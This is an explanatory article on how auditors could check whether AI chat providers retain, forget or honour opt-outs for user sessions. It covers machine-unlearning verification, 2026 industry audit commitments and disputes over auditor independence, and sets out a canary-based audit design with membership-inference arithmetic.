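Testing the new model's behavior is a useful extra check, but Che and colleagues show that a model can pass a test of forgetting while the content remains recoverable. The weights alone can't settle the matter either, so an auditor needs evidence of how the company updated the model. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for a company to prove cryptographically that it updated the model without the deleted record and did not put the record back later. The method was tested on simple regressions and small neural networks, which are far smaller than a chatbot.

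Checks without such proofs are easier to cheat. *Verification of Machine Unlearning Is Fragile* (2024) describes how a dishonest company could pass common verification checks while keeping what the model learned from the data.

### What companies let auditors see

External audits of AI companies are about to become more common, but they will mostly examine risks other than the retention of user sessions. On September 29, 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that they committed to controls on their models' capabilities and alignment, including controls for cyber, biological and chemical risks and for unintended access to technical systems. An external auditor or evaluator is to assess whether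 those controls work.

In December, the companies agreed to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety" by December 31, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The published commitments don't mention training data or users' privacy. A company could add these subjects to the auditor's contract but could meet the deadline without them. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for finishing an audit, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

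The accord also does not specify who counts as an independent auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality, and that customers might mistake a favorable report on a narrow question for a general endorsement. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments, so she would benefit from stricter requirements, but her concern applies to privacy. An auditor who checked only whether ChatGPT refuses to reveal phone numbers could truthfully report a pass without testing whether the model had retained them.

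Companies have also tried to control what auditors publish. In September, Anthropic's chief executive said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed editorial independence days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the discussions who said both companies had sought significant control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators working inside them would carry trade secrets to rivals, and one proposal was to have employees watch the evaluators work.

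Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged that it approves reports from new evaluators, and that OpenAI defended cuts that protect confidential information. Reuters also notes that the companies choose their evaluators, and that information they regard as trade secrets can overlap with what evaluators need to judge risk. The overlap would be especially large in a privacy audit, because the composition of the training data is both the main evidence and a closely guarded secret.

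### An audit for a provider that trains on chats

An auditor might examine a provider that fine-tunes a new chat model every few months on sessions from users who have left training switched on. The provider also uses sessions to train reward models and generate synthetic text. It promises to exclude users who opt out, and it claims a per-user differential privacy bound, ε.

1. The auditor invents 3,000 users and writes several realistic sessions for each. She assigns them at random to three groups of about 1,000. One group uses the product with training switched on, another opts out, and she never submits the sessions of the last.
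2. The provider's management agrees to this in advance, but the staff who prepare the data don't know which accounts are hers. *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models*, a 2026 paper on models of DNA, points out that a data holder who can recognize canaries could filter them out before training and make the audit useless.
3. Some sessions contain random codes. Others contain an invented method with an arbitrary detail, such as one of 1,000 possible settings for a fictional program, because a privacy filter may remove a code but will probably leave a method. The auditor varies how often each secret appears and whether the user's message already contains it, since Schwarzschild and colleagues found that this context strongly affects memorization.
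4. Before training, the provider commits to every dataset, including prompts, ratings and synthetic text, along with its code and settings. The auditor traces her own sessions through the lineage and later repeats random stretches of training.
5. She tests the finished model with access to its weights, and the public product as customers see it. She also trains a separate model on the synthetic text to look for leaks there.
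6. The provider repeats the fine-tuning five times with a selection of the invented users and five times without them.
7. The auditor asks the provider to delete 200 of the users whose sessions it trained on, then checks its storage, its lineage and the next model.

The auditor can use the opted-out group to check whether the provider keeps its promise. Suppose her membership test flags 40% of the users whose sessions were used in training and 1% of those whose sessions she never submitted. If the provider respects the opt-out, she should flag about 10 of the 1,000 opted-out users. If a fault lets the sessions of 5% of them into training, she should flag about 30, which would be very unlikely if the opt-out were working. If the fault affects only 1%, she should flag about 14 and could easily miss it.

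The other two groups test the claimed ε. With about 2,000 guesses, the highest lower bound on ε that the auditor could report is 6.5. She could therefore expose a false claim of ε = 2 if the model leaked enough, but not a false claim of ε = 8. To show that the claimed ε holds, the provider would still need a proof and code that follows it.

The deletion test works the same way. If the 200 users still influence the next model as strongly as before, the auditor should flag about 80 of them, compared with about 2 if their influence is gone.

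The contract should let the auditor publish her conclusions and methods, along with a list of anything the provider refused to show her. The provider could remove trade secrets and security details but not change the findings. The report should name the model version and every route into training that the audit covered, because a pass for the chat model is no evidence that a coding agent trained on different data would also pass.
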